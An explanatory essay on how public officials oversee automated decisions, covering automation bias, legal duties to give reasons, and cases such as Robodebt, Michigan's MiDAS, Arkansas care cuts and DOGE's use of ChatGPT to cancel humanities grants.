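# What public officials need to know to oversee automated decisions

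## What does an official who oversees automated decisions do?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make all or part of a decision about a person. Governments use it to set benefits, assess tax, match faces, flag suspected fraud and issue penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers systems that make a decision or recommend one to an official. It also covers systems that only summarise a file or supply facts for a later decision by matching records held by different bodies. Even a simple program that applies a formula from a statute counts as automated decision-making, as does an artificial intelligence model.

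Agencies often have an official check an automated system's output before it affects anyone. An overseer is an official whose job is to check the output and who may change or stop it. An override is a decision by the overseer to depart from the output. The whole process is called a human-machine loop because the output and the overseer's judgement together produce the decision, and either the system or the overseer can introduce an error.

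*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so merely being near the screen does not count. Particular people must be assigned and trained to monitor a system and intervene when its output or use creates a risk. Their oversight is judged by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

Whether an official is meaningfully involved in a decision can affect which legal safeguards apply. Under the British *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and extra safeguards apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A parallel provision for the police, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test of involvement, but a legal effect counts only if it is adverse.

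### Approval, monitoring and review

Overseers do three different jobs. In approval, an official looks at each decision and must sign it before it takes effect. In monitoring, the system acts by itself while an official watches and steps in where something looks wrong, so if the official does nothing, every decision goes through. In review, an official reopens a decision that has already taken effect, because the person concerned has complained or appealed.

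*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares required approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. The two can look much the same on a screen. Suppose one office requires a click before any letter goes out, and another gives its staff two days to stop a letter that will otherwise be sent. If half the staff in each office fall ill, the office with the gate builds up a backlog, while the office with the switch sends out letters that nobody has read.

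Requiring a person to approve every case does not guarantee scrutiny, because that person can click "approve" without thinking. Baum and Laux decline to call someone in this role an overseer. They reserve the word for someone outside the decision process who has the preparation and power to step in and correct it. Their worry is fair, since someone who has to keep the work moving has less distance from it. But they accept that the person approving cases is sometimes the only plausible candidate for overseer. That may well be true in a benefits office, which is a reason to use the word more broadly than they do.

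Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on the country's general data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if it comes before the agency applies the decision to the person, while the official can still change it. On that reading, occasional spot checks are not enough, because an agency that checks only a sample of its decisions is still making solely automated decisions in every case outside the sample.

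The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists safeguards for people subject to such decisions, including ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A reviewing official therefore has the person's own account of what happened, which an approving official often lacks. But the penalty may already have come out of the person's income, and the reviewer sees only the cases of people who complained.

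Review of this kind differs from periodic inspection of a system's logs. Baum and Laux treat inspection as delayed correction, in which someone reads a week's results and adjusts the settings for later weeks. The adjustment does not help people whose cases the system got wrong last week. Gaube and colleagues place inspection in a separate layer of oversight, typically with developers who look for trends across many cases, and add another layer for compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts.

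### Who the officials are

Caseworkers are the most obvious officials who oversee automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support, and the advisers who met the job seekers had the authority to override it. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing on why human checks on automated systems disappoint, describes this case and another in Durham, in northern England. From 2017, police officers there used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, but the officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. In the Basque Country, both police and judges use a score for the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner.

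Border officers deal with travellers whose faces do not match their passport photographs, and tax staff deal with returns that a program has flagged. Hearing officers become involved when somebody appeals, and may have to weigh a computer's output as evidence years after anyone last examined the system that produced it.

Managers who buy and configure systems may never open a case file, but they shape decisions in advance by choosing the product, setting the threshold above which it raises a flag, and deciding how many minutes a caseworker gets for each flag. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a short guide for the public sector, includes a checklist for the people responsible for procurement. However, careful purchasing does not replace checking individual decisions. The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement,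 because that work happens long before any decision about a real person.

### Coded rules and learned patterns

How a system reaches its output determines what an overseer can check. Some systems apply coded rules, which people write and the program follows in the same way every time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Other systems use machine learning, a family of techniques. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes these techniques as learning from patterns in past data to predict or classify. To identify risky claims, for example, the program derives a pattern from old cases and applies it to new ones, without anyone writing down what a risky claim looks like.

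With a rule-based system, the overseer sees a result and, if the system shows them, the rule and the figures that produced it. She can then redo the calculation by hand and find an income figure that is wrong. A bad rule is much harder to detect from one case, because it gives the same result in every case that meets its conditions. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how much damage a simple method can do without machine learning. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Zerilli and colleagues trace the false debts to "income-averaging", which treats a year's earnings as though they had arrived in equal instalments.

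With a learned system, the overseer usually sees a score or a category, perhaps with a few contributing factors, and cannot check it by redoing a calculation. The score reflects how people with similar records turned out in the past, so a person who has done nothing wrong may score high even when the system works as its builders intended. The ICO warns that such predictions always have a margin of error, and that what is true of a large part of the population may not be true of an individual. The overseer therefore has to look for separate evidence about the person, which closer study of the score will not provide.

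Many systems combine coded rules with learned models. FST Media, a trade publication, describes an Australian debt-collection system that decides when to seek a garnishee order, which takes money from a debtor's bank account. Coded rules test each debtor against 11 criteria for inclusion and 16 for exclusion, and since September 2018 a learned model has helped to identify vulnerable people and exclude them. Once the system clears a case, a person authorises the order. That person has to judge both the result of the rules and the model's prediction, which can be wrong for different reasons.

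### One flag, from data match to penalty notice

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a system that flags 1,000 claims a month for a penalty. Of these flags, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, but nobody at the agency knows in advance which are wrong. Officials must confirm or cancel each flag, and no penalty notice goes out until an official confirms the flag.

One of the flags concerns a woman who cleans offices part time. She declared £400 of wages for May. The tax office's file, which comes from employers' payroll returns, shows that her employer paid her £900 that month. A coded rule in the system flags the £500 difference as undeclared earnings. The £500 was her April pay, which arrived late, and she had already declared it in April. Under the agency's law, wages count in the month the work was done, so she owes nothing. The official has five chances to find this error, or another one,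 before the notice goes out.

1. The system joins the benefit file to the tax file by name, date of birth and an identity number. It may have joined two different people. The official can compare the employer and the address in both files. Here they agree.

2. It then sets the pay recorded for May against the declaration for May. This is where the flag goes wrong, because one file records when the employer paid and the other records when the woman worked. Her payslip, which she uploaded with her claim, has a line for April arrears. The official can open it.

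3. The rule treats any gap above a fixed amount as undeclared earnings. The official can check whether the money counts as earnings at all. A refund of travel costs, for instance, might not.

4. A penalty requires fault, and the agency's law excuses a claimant who had a good reason for not declaring. The system has no field for reasons. The official can read the record of phone calls and letters, and has to make a judgement that no program has made for her.

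5. Finally the system fills in the amount and drafts the notice. The official can check the calculation, and whether the letter explains the reasons and the way to appeal, before she confirms or cancels.

Guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman supports some of these steps. The Ombudsman advises agencies to verify, where possible, information that did not come directly from the individual, such as the tax file here. It also tells them to get independent legal advice before automating discretion, meaning choices that the law leaves to a decision-maker's judgement. Deciding fault is one of those choices, so an official who confirms the flag without considering fault has not completed the decision.

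If the official confirms the decision, the cleaner can still appeal, and a hearing officer can read the same payslip. But by then the notice has gone out, and the error will be corrected only if the cleaner knows she can appeal and has time to do it.

### How the check fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The usual formal definition comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes them as describing the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". At the benefits agency, an official who has confirmed several hundred flags, nearly all of them right, stops opening the payslips. On most days this habit causes no errors, because nine flags in ten are right whether or not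 she opens the payslip.

An official makes a commission error when she follows a wrong output even though other available information contradicts it. For example, she confirms the cleaner's penalty although the payslip in the file contradicts it.

An official makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another claimant has a second job with an employer who files no payroll returns. The job is missing from the tax file, so the system raises no flag. The official who renews the claim assumes that nothing is wrong and overlooks a letter from the second employer. An agency that studies only the month's 1,000 flags will never find this mistake, because the claim is not among them.

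*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that when an automated aid is imperfect, automation bias leads people both to miss events it doesn't announce and to follow its wrong advice. Skitka's team measured both errors in an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

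The experiment tested students using a joystick, not caseworkers, so it does not show how often an official would make the same mistake. The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, even though the aid introduced new errors. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed its wrong instructions. This does not fit Zerilli and colleagues' description of automation bias as blind trust, and it suggests that telling an official that the system makes mistakes may help less than one would hope.

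An official draws on three kinds of knowledge to cancel the cleaner's flag. Domain expertise covers the law, facts and people involved in the decision, such as the rule that wages count in the month when the work was done. System knowledge covers what a particular system measures, what data it uses and where it fails, such as the tax file recording the date of payment. Interaction knowledge covers how people, including the official herself, use and misuse a system's output. It might lead her to open the payslip even after several hundred flags have turned out to be right.

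## Why does reasoned use of an automated system require expertise about the machine and its users together?

Someone at the benefits agency decided how large a gap between two files must be for the system to flag it. Suppose the threshold is £200. A £600 threshold would not have flagged the cleaner, whose gap was £500, but it would have missed people who really had hidden a few hundred pounds of wages. Data can show how many mistakes of each kind a threshold produces, but not which kind is worse.

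Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that design choices in automated systems are policy choices, and that an American agency owes reasons for them much as it would for a regulation. They argue that it also owes reasons for the screens and staff rules through which officials use a system's output. To give good reasons, the agency has to understand both the software and the people who work with it.

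Mulligan and Bamberger complained in 2019 that agencies were hardly making these choices at all. Agencies bought most systems ready-made, under purchasing rules concerned with price and fair competition among bidders. Wisconsin, for example, used a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. When a defendant named Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, the courts could not work out how it took account of gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had considered the matter. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked for records on six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development.

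### Design choices as policy

Choosing a system's goal involves assumptions about how people behave. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops serving East African Muslim communities from accepting food stamps, because a system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and many round-dollar totals as suspicious. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in groups of two or three, families without transport bought a lot at once, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The system relied on the assumption that fraud looks the same everywhere. Mulligan and Bamberger consider the choice between one model for everybody and several for different groups a policy decision.

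Designers also have to choose a target variable, which is what the model predicts. Nobody can observe every crime, so the builders of reoffending tools use rearrest instead. But rearrest also depends on where the police patrol, so a model that predicts it will pass on the effects of past policing. Training data raise similar problems. A review of COMPAS for California's prisons found that the tool's data left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications.

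Someone then has to set the system's cut-off score. Amazon sold its face-matching service with a default cut-off of 80 per cent confidence, although its own guidance recommended 99 per cent or more for many police uses. When American Civil Liberties Union researchers tested the service at the default, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A police force that kept the default was still adopting a policy on how many false matches to tolerate.

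The benefits agency wants to find hidden earnings, but its rule also catches wages that arrive late, as the cleaner's did. On Mulligan and Bamberger's view, officials should notice this before buying the system. They could then change the rule, or say openly why they accept the false flags.

### Reasons that a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies act, allows a court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge applying this test asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision, not whether she would have made the same choice.

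The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The federal road-safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court held that the agency had not justified the change, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and that it may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

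The reasons must also date from the time of the decision. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), points out that courts reject explanations an agency puts together after somebody sues. An agency that buys a system therefore cannot wait for a lawsuit before asking the programmers why they chose £200.

Judges have already applied this kind of review to technical tools. In 1990 a federal appeals court sent a mine-safety decision back to the agency, which had analysed the dangers that carbon monoxide monitors might miss but had ignored false alarms. In 2007 the same court held that the regulator of truck drivers' hours had to disclose the method behind its model of fatigue and crash risk. Courts could easily apply the same review to a fraud model.

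Mulligan and Bamberger would not require this treatment for purchases of systems for internal housekeeping, such as managing supplies. They are concerned with designs that narrow what officials can decide later, or that settle a question of values the statute left open. Their precedents include a 1974 case in which the court thought a scoring table for parole would steer decisions so strongly that the Parole Board should have consulted the public first. In another case, from 1996, officials had turned a regulation requiring "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals into a requirement for fences eight feet high. Officials cannot derive eight feet from the word "appropriate", just as they cannot derive £200 from a law about undeclared earnings. However, both cases concerned the duty to consult the public, so Mulligan and Bamberger are using them as analogies.

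If American law governed the benefits agency, a good record would include information missing from the vendor's invoice: why the agency chose £200, how many flags it expected to be wrong, and why it found that number acceptable.

### Results without the reasoning

Citron wrote mainly about systems that apply coded rules. She worried that programmers were changing the law as they translated it into software. Colorado's benefits system, for instance, asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. An investigator with access to the code can at least find a rule like that and ask who put it there.

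A learned model may contain no such rule. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that its training data show what professionals decided but not why. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its £200 rule with a model trained on ten years of confirmed and cancelled flags. Officials who opened the payslips cancelled flags like the cleaner's, while officials in a hurry confirmed them, and both decisions are treated as correct in the training data. If most of the officials were in a hurry, the model will reproduce their mistakes on new claimants.

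Even a model trained only on careful decisions may reach the same results without using the same reasoning. For example, it might clear the right people based on their employer's pattern of paying late every spring, then start making mistakes when the employer changes its payroll dates. Officials can also adapt when the law or the research changes, but a model's goal stays the same until somebody changes it.

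Arbitrary-and-capricious review depends on the agency giving public reasons, and has never required access to anyone's thoughts. Human experts often work by intuition too, and cannot fully explain their own judgements. An agency could give public reasons for using an opaque model, including tests showing that it was accurate on the agency's own claims. The agency would still have to explain why those tests measured the right thing. If they only compared the model's output with past penalties, they would mark the model correct when it repeated the hurried officials' mistakes.

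Software that explains a model's output does not supply these reasons either. Mulligan and Bamberger distinguish explaining how a model works from justifying its design. The cleaner's flag might come with the message "Employer's payments exceed declared wages by £500", which accurately and completely explains why the flag appeared. Justifying the design would require showing that the date of payment is good evidence of when she did the work, and it isn't. An official who sees only the explanation may easily mistake it for a reason to impose the penalty.

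### The official's part in the decision

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that automation bias may lead staff to defer to a system, particularly over time, even if the agency says it merely supports decisions and officials remain free to disagree. They acknowledge that this does not always happen. Angèle Christin, who studied how courts use risk scores, found a judge who ignored the scores and probation officers who adjusted the inputs until they got the score they wanted. An agency therefore has to find out how its own staff use the system rather than assume that they follow it or that they exercise independent judgment.

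Whether the system's design is defensible depends partly on how many of its errors officials catch. Of the benefits agency's 1,000 monthly flags, 100 are wrong. If officials catch 80 of those, 20 people receive penalties they do not owe, and if officials catch only 10, 90 people do. A £200 threshold may be justified in the first case but not in the second. Lowering the threshold to £100 would produce more flags and leave less time for each, so officials might also become worse at spotting the wrong ones. Judging the threshold therefore requires knowledge of both the system's error rate and the staff who review its flags. Mulligan and Bamberger do not make this calculation, but it illustrates why they ask for expertise about the "human-machine loop" and not just technical expertise.

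This expertise would inform what the screen shows, including whether and how to display uncertainty. At the benefits agency, the payslip could appear beside the payroll figure, with a note that one flag in ten is wrong. Mulligan and Bamberger also want staff to be able to see and adjust important settings and to send back disagreements that improve the system. But they doubt that information alone is enough. After Loomis's case, reports containing COMPAS scores had to include a warning to Wisconsin's sentencing judges that nobody had validated the tool on the state's population. It is hard to say what a judge without statistical training should do with that warning.

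On staff policies, Mulligan and Bamberger cite Citron, who feared that the hearing officers deciding appeals would presume the computer was right. She proposed that agencies tell these officers that automated systems are fallible and train them explicitly about automation bias, citing laboratory findings that such training increases scrutiny and workshops that had taught federal judges to assess scientific evidence. She also proposed that agencies require hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a system's output, naming the computer-generated facts or legal findings they used. She compared these measures to cautionary instructions for a jury, which are much milder than excluding the evidence.

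At the cleaner's appeal, a hearing officer with this training would know that she might be inclined to believe the £500 figure simply because a computer produced it. Because she must also explain her decision, she would have to write something like "I relied on the tax file to find that the claimant earned £900 in May". Writing that sentence gives her a chance to notice the confusion over dates. If she misses it, the cleaner can still dispute that specific finding and a court can check it.

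Mulligan and Bamberger extend the duty to agency staff in general, which takes much more staff time. If each explanation takes five minutes, explaining all 1,000 decisions would take the benefits agency about 83 hours a month. Explaining only the cancelled flags would take about eight, even if officials found every error. A busy manager will be tempted to require reasons only from staff who disagree with the system.

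Some governments have required people to justify disagreeing with an automated system. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a New Jersey law that makes judges explain on the record why they depart from a risk score, which takes time and exposes them to blame if the person they release commits a crime. More recently, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* reports that officials presumed the tool's recommendations were correct and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. Citron's rule would instead have required written justification from those who agreed with the tool.

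### How far the law requires it

Mulligan and Bamberger combine claims about existing law with proposals for its future. Courts already apply review for arbitrariness to formulas and models, but Mulligan and Bamberger say only that reliance on a system chosen without deliberation "should be" open to challenge. They also call for expertise about how staff use a system, and the staff policies they endorse come from Citron, who was recommending what agencies ought to do. This call for expertise bears most directly on overseers. It is a sensible extension of a legal principle, but no court decision establishes it. The Administrative Procedure Act also binds only federal agencies, while several of the examples, including COMPAS, come from states and cities with their own administrative law.

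Courts have limited opportunities to examine a purchase. As Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge, usually only a losing bidder can challenge one, and the act exempts contracts and internal management from its requirement of public consultation. A 2026 ruling shows that judges will sometimes intervene. Anthropic, an AI company, sued after the Trump administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its products. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the defence department was free to choose its AI vendor, but found that its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was arbitrary and capricious because the department had not followed established processes. The ruling helps a vendor excluded by the government but does not help a claimant who objects to the design of a system the government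 bought.

The cleaner would do better to challenge her penalty. Under American law, courts review only "final" agency action, which completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A penalty notice meets that test, but a default setting or the position of a button rarely would by itself. She would argue that the agency had no good reason to treat the date of payment as proof of when she worked, and the layout of the official's screen might be used as evidence. In the cases that Mulligan and Bamberger rely on, however, judges reviewed formulas, numerical limits and models, not screens.

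She would have one advantage that she lacked when they wrote. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts how the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024. The court would therefore decide for itself whether wages count when the claimant earns them or when the employer pays them, because that is a question of interpretation.

Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, predicted that a federal court would eventually have to review an agency decision that relied heavily on AI. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants by the National Endowment for the Humanities. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how two DOGE staff members fed grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity,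 equity and inclusion. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that they did not tell the chatbot how they defined DEI, the target variable they had chosen. One grant it flagged was for a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience.

The government argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided context. The judge rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the resulting classifications and rationales. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes her calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". At least in her court, an agency is responsible for the reasons it takes from a machine.

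The case is weaker authority on how much reasoning an agency owes, because accounts of the outcome differ. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). Techdirt (2026) reports that the judge agreed, while IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* gives her grounds as free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of statutory authority.

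### When a machine writes the reasons

ChatGPT gave the DOGE staff a rationale for each classification. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a more ambitious plan in Nevada, where the state's employment department intended to use Google's generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a ruling with an analysis. The department hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Experts quoted in press reports warned that a court could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a mistake the referee overlooked might survive a further appeal.

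Citron expected that having to write reasons would make officials examine the basis for their decisions. If software writes the reasons, an official can meet the requirement in seconds. In the cleaner's case, the software might produce "The employer paid £900 in May and the claimant declared £400". Both statements are accurate, but the penalty would still be wrong.

Pasquale wants human officials to articulate their own reasons in response to the arguments people make. He finds some support in *State Farm*, where the Court required an agency to "articulate" its explanation. He thinks the word suggests actual thought, but it is weak support for his view. American courts are reluctant to investigate an official's mental process, and they might accept a coherent explanation that fits the evidence, whoever drafted it.

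In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had relied on a summary of representations about land that First Nations women considered sacred, although a statute required him to consider the representations themselves. The judges said that he had to know what they contained and form his own view of them. Where a statute imposes a similar duty, an official who signed a chatbot's summary without knowing what the claimant had written would probably breach it. The breach would be difficult to prove. Pasquale notes that the law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" for officials, but doubts them because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify.

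A duty to give reasons could still have some effect if it required evidence that the official had checked the flag. Before showing its draft, the system could require her to name a document she had opened to test the flag and say what it showed. She could cite the cleaner's payslip, but restating the payroll figure would not be enough. A chatbot with access to the whole file could invent this note too, so the agency would need a log of the documents she opened.

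Caputo would put more weight on testing whole systems. He notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. He also warns that procedural demands accumulate. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. This is a fair objection to Mulligan and Bamberger, because they would add more procedure, while a single audit can serve thousands of decisions. An audit at the benefits agency could measure how often the system was wrong and how often officials noticed, but it could not show whether anyone had opened the cleaner's payslip.

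## How does officials' expertise support the legitimacy of delegated enforcement powers?

If the benefits agency cannot explain why its system flagged the cleaner, it may lose her case. The law professors Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that such an agency also weakens its claim to hold delegated power at all.

Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives to an agency, or an agency head gives to an official, to decide cases or enforce the law. Nobody elected the official who confirms the cleaner's penalty, so her power needs some justification. Here, a power is legitimate if it is justified, whether or not the public accepts it.

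### Why legislatures hand over power

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, yet federal agencies write binding rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. The usual defence is called functionalist because it rests on what agencies can do. A few hundred legislators and their staff cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy and keep up as each field changes. Congress therefore sets up agencies that can learn one field thoroughly, adapt to new conditions and fit a general policy to a particular case. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress "simply cannot do its job" without delegating.

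The legal test for delegating power to an agency is loose. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a delegation for lacking one since 1935. In 2025 it kept the test when it upheld the fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Some scholars would rather shrink the agencies. Calo and Citron cite David Schoenbrod, who complains that delegation lets Congress take credit for popular decisions and blame officials for the rest.

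The functionalist defence justifies an agency's power by the agency's abilities, so it holds only while the agency has those abilities. Calo and Citron ask what remains of this justification if the agency hands its work to software that nobody there understands or can adjust. Most earlier critics, including Citron, had asked how to restore the notice and hearings that people lost when agencies automated decisions. Calo and Citron would object even to a system that gave perfect notice if it displaced officials' knowledge and discretion.

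They distinguish this from the older complaint about contracting out public work. A contractor's employees can know the field, give reasons and respond when circumstances change. Software that an agency cannot explain offers none of this, and Congress could buy it from a vendor without an agency.

Whether agencies really are giving up their expertise is a question of fact, and Calo and Citron answer it mainly from lawsuits.

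### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help people with severe disabilities wash, dress and eat at home. For about seventeen years, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought the tier was wrong could not move the person to another.

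Calo and Citron report that the algorithm recorded a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued the state, found this and other faults by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. According to The Markup (2020), the vendor had also failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and this error cut the hours of hundreds of people.

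De Liban's first client was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia, whose care had fallen from 46 hours a week to 35. At the trial he asked Brant Fries, who had designed the algorithm, to work through her case by hand. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) describes how Fries found that the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. Fries testified that the algorithm ran to 17 pages of code, which someone then had to translate into the vendor's software. He also accepted that there were probably other mistakes, and offered no systematic way to find them.

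Calo and Citron write that the agency and its partners admitted under cross-examination that they had missed the errors and often lacked the expertise to find them. Their account relies on trial transcripts and an interview with De Liban, the winning side's lawyer. The mistake in Jacobs's case is harder to dispute, because the algorithm's own author found it and the state's lawyer conceded it.

By the plaintiffs' own figures, the change cut hours for 47 per cent of the people in the programme and raised them for 43 per cent. Calo and Citron give only the first number. State administrators distrusted the old method because they thought that nurses might play favourites, and federal officials, who help to pay for the programme, agreed. Arkansas gave up its nurses' judgement partly because these federal officials wanted it to. When the state later wanted to go back to nurses, one of them replied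 that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency spent close to $45 million on MiDAS, a system that began operating in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' declarations with records from employers and other agencies, and treated discrepancies as fraud. It also averaged wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings, much as under Robodebt. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages, tax refunds and bank accounts.

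Published error rates for MiDAS range from 64 to 93 per cent, and Calo and Citron give several of them. The 93 per cent figure comes from an early review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, which the Associated Press reported in January 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count and covers every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

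| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

These figures do not match the overall reversal rate of 64 per cent that Calo and Citron give. A reversal also did not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could not judge intent, and honest mistakes were treated as fraud because no official considered it.

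An investigator had handled more than a third of the cases in the review, although Calo and Citron write that the agency "made no effort to check the system's findings". The reversal rate in those cases was about half the rate for the computer alone. The investigators may have caught errors, or the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. Even so, more than four in ten of the findings they had handled were reversed.

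The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the reversals, but covers only cases that had involved staff. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 per cent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. The investigators had followed a bad agency rule. Officials who know their jobs well can still make many wrong decisions if their agency has misunderstood what its data prove.

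### How far two failures go

Idaho's health agency built its own tool for setting disabled people's care budgets and therefore could not blame a vendor. A federal court found that more than 18 per cent of the records behind the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The agency had also known that up to 15 per cent of recipients would get too little money. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the employees who had worked on the tool, each said that somebody else was responsible.

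Similar disputes have continued. In May 2026 a disabled man in Nebraska sued over a tool the state uses to set care levels and budgets. The tool comes from interRAI, the non-profit that also licensed the Arkansas algorithm. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026), which gives the plaintiff's account, alleges that the state relied on secret criteria and never explained the cut.

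Calo and Citron acknowledge that such cases can prove little. People sue over the worst systems, so these are presumably extreme examples, although there may be many others that nobody has challenged. Most of the examples come from states, whereas the functionalist theory is about federal agencies. Officials could, in principle, become experts in the systems they run, and vendors could build systems that leave room for discretion. Calo and Citron doubt this will happen, "given two decades of evidence", but they do not rule it out.

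The lawsuits do not show how common the problem is, because nobody has counted the systems that work tolerably well. The argument is also broader than its evidence supports. Michigan's agency misused its power to punish fraud but could still process ordinary claims, so its failure with MiDAS is more a reason to doubt its fraud findings than to doubt that it should exist. Calo and Citron do not want to abolish agencies, and they blame agencies' turn to automation mostly on years of underfunding. They want agencies to adopt technology only where it strengthens the reasons for giving them power.

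### The case for automation

The strongest reply comes from Cary Coglianese, another American law professor. He and David Lehr argued that machine learning is compatible with the constitutional limits on delegation. They reasoned that someone has to give a learning system a goal in precise mathematical terms, which is more guidance than Congress usually gives an official, and that an algorithm has no private interest to pursue. Calo and Citron answer that a number for a computer to maximise is very different from a principle for officials to apply. They also say that passing the legal test does not show that the reasons for delegating still hold.

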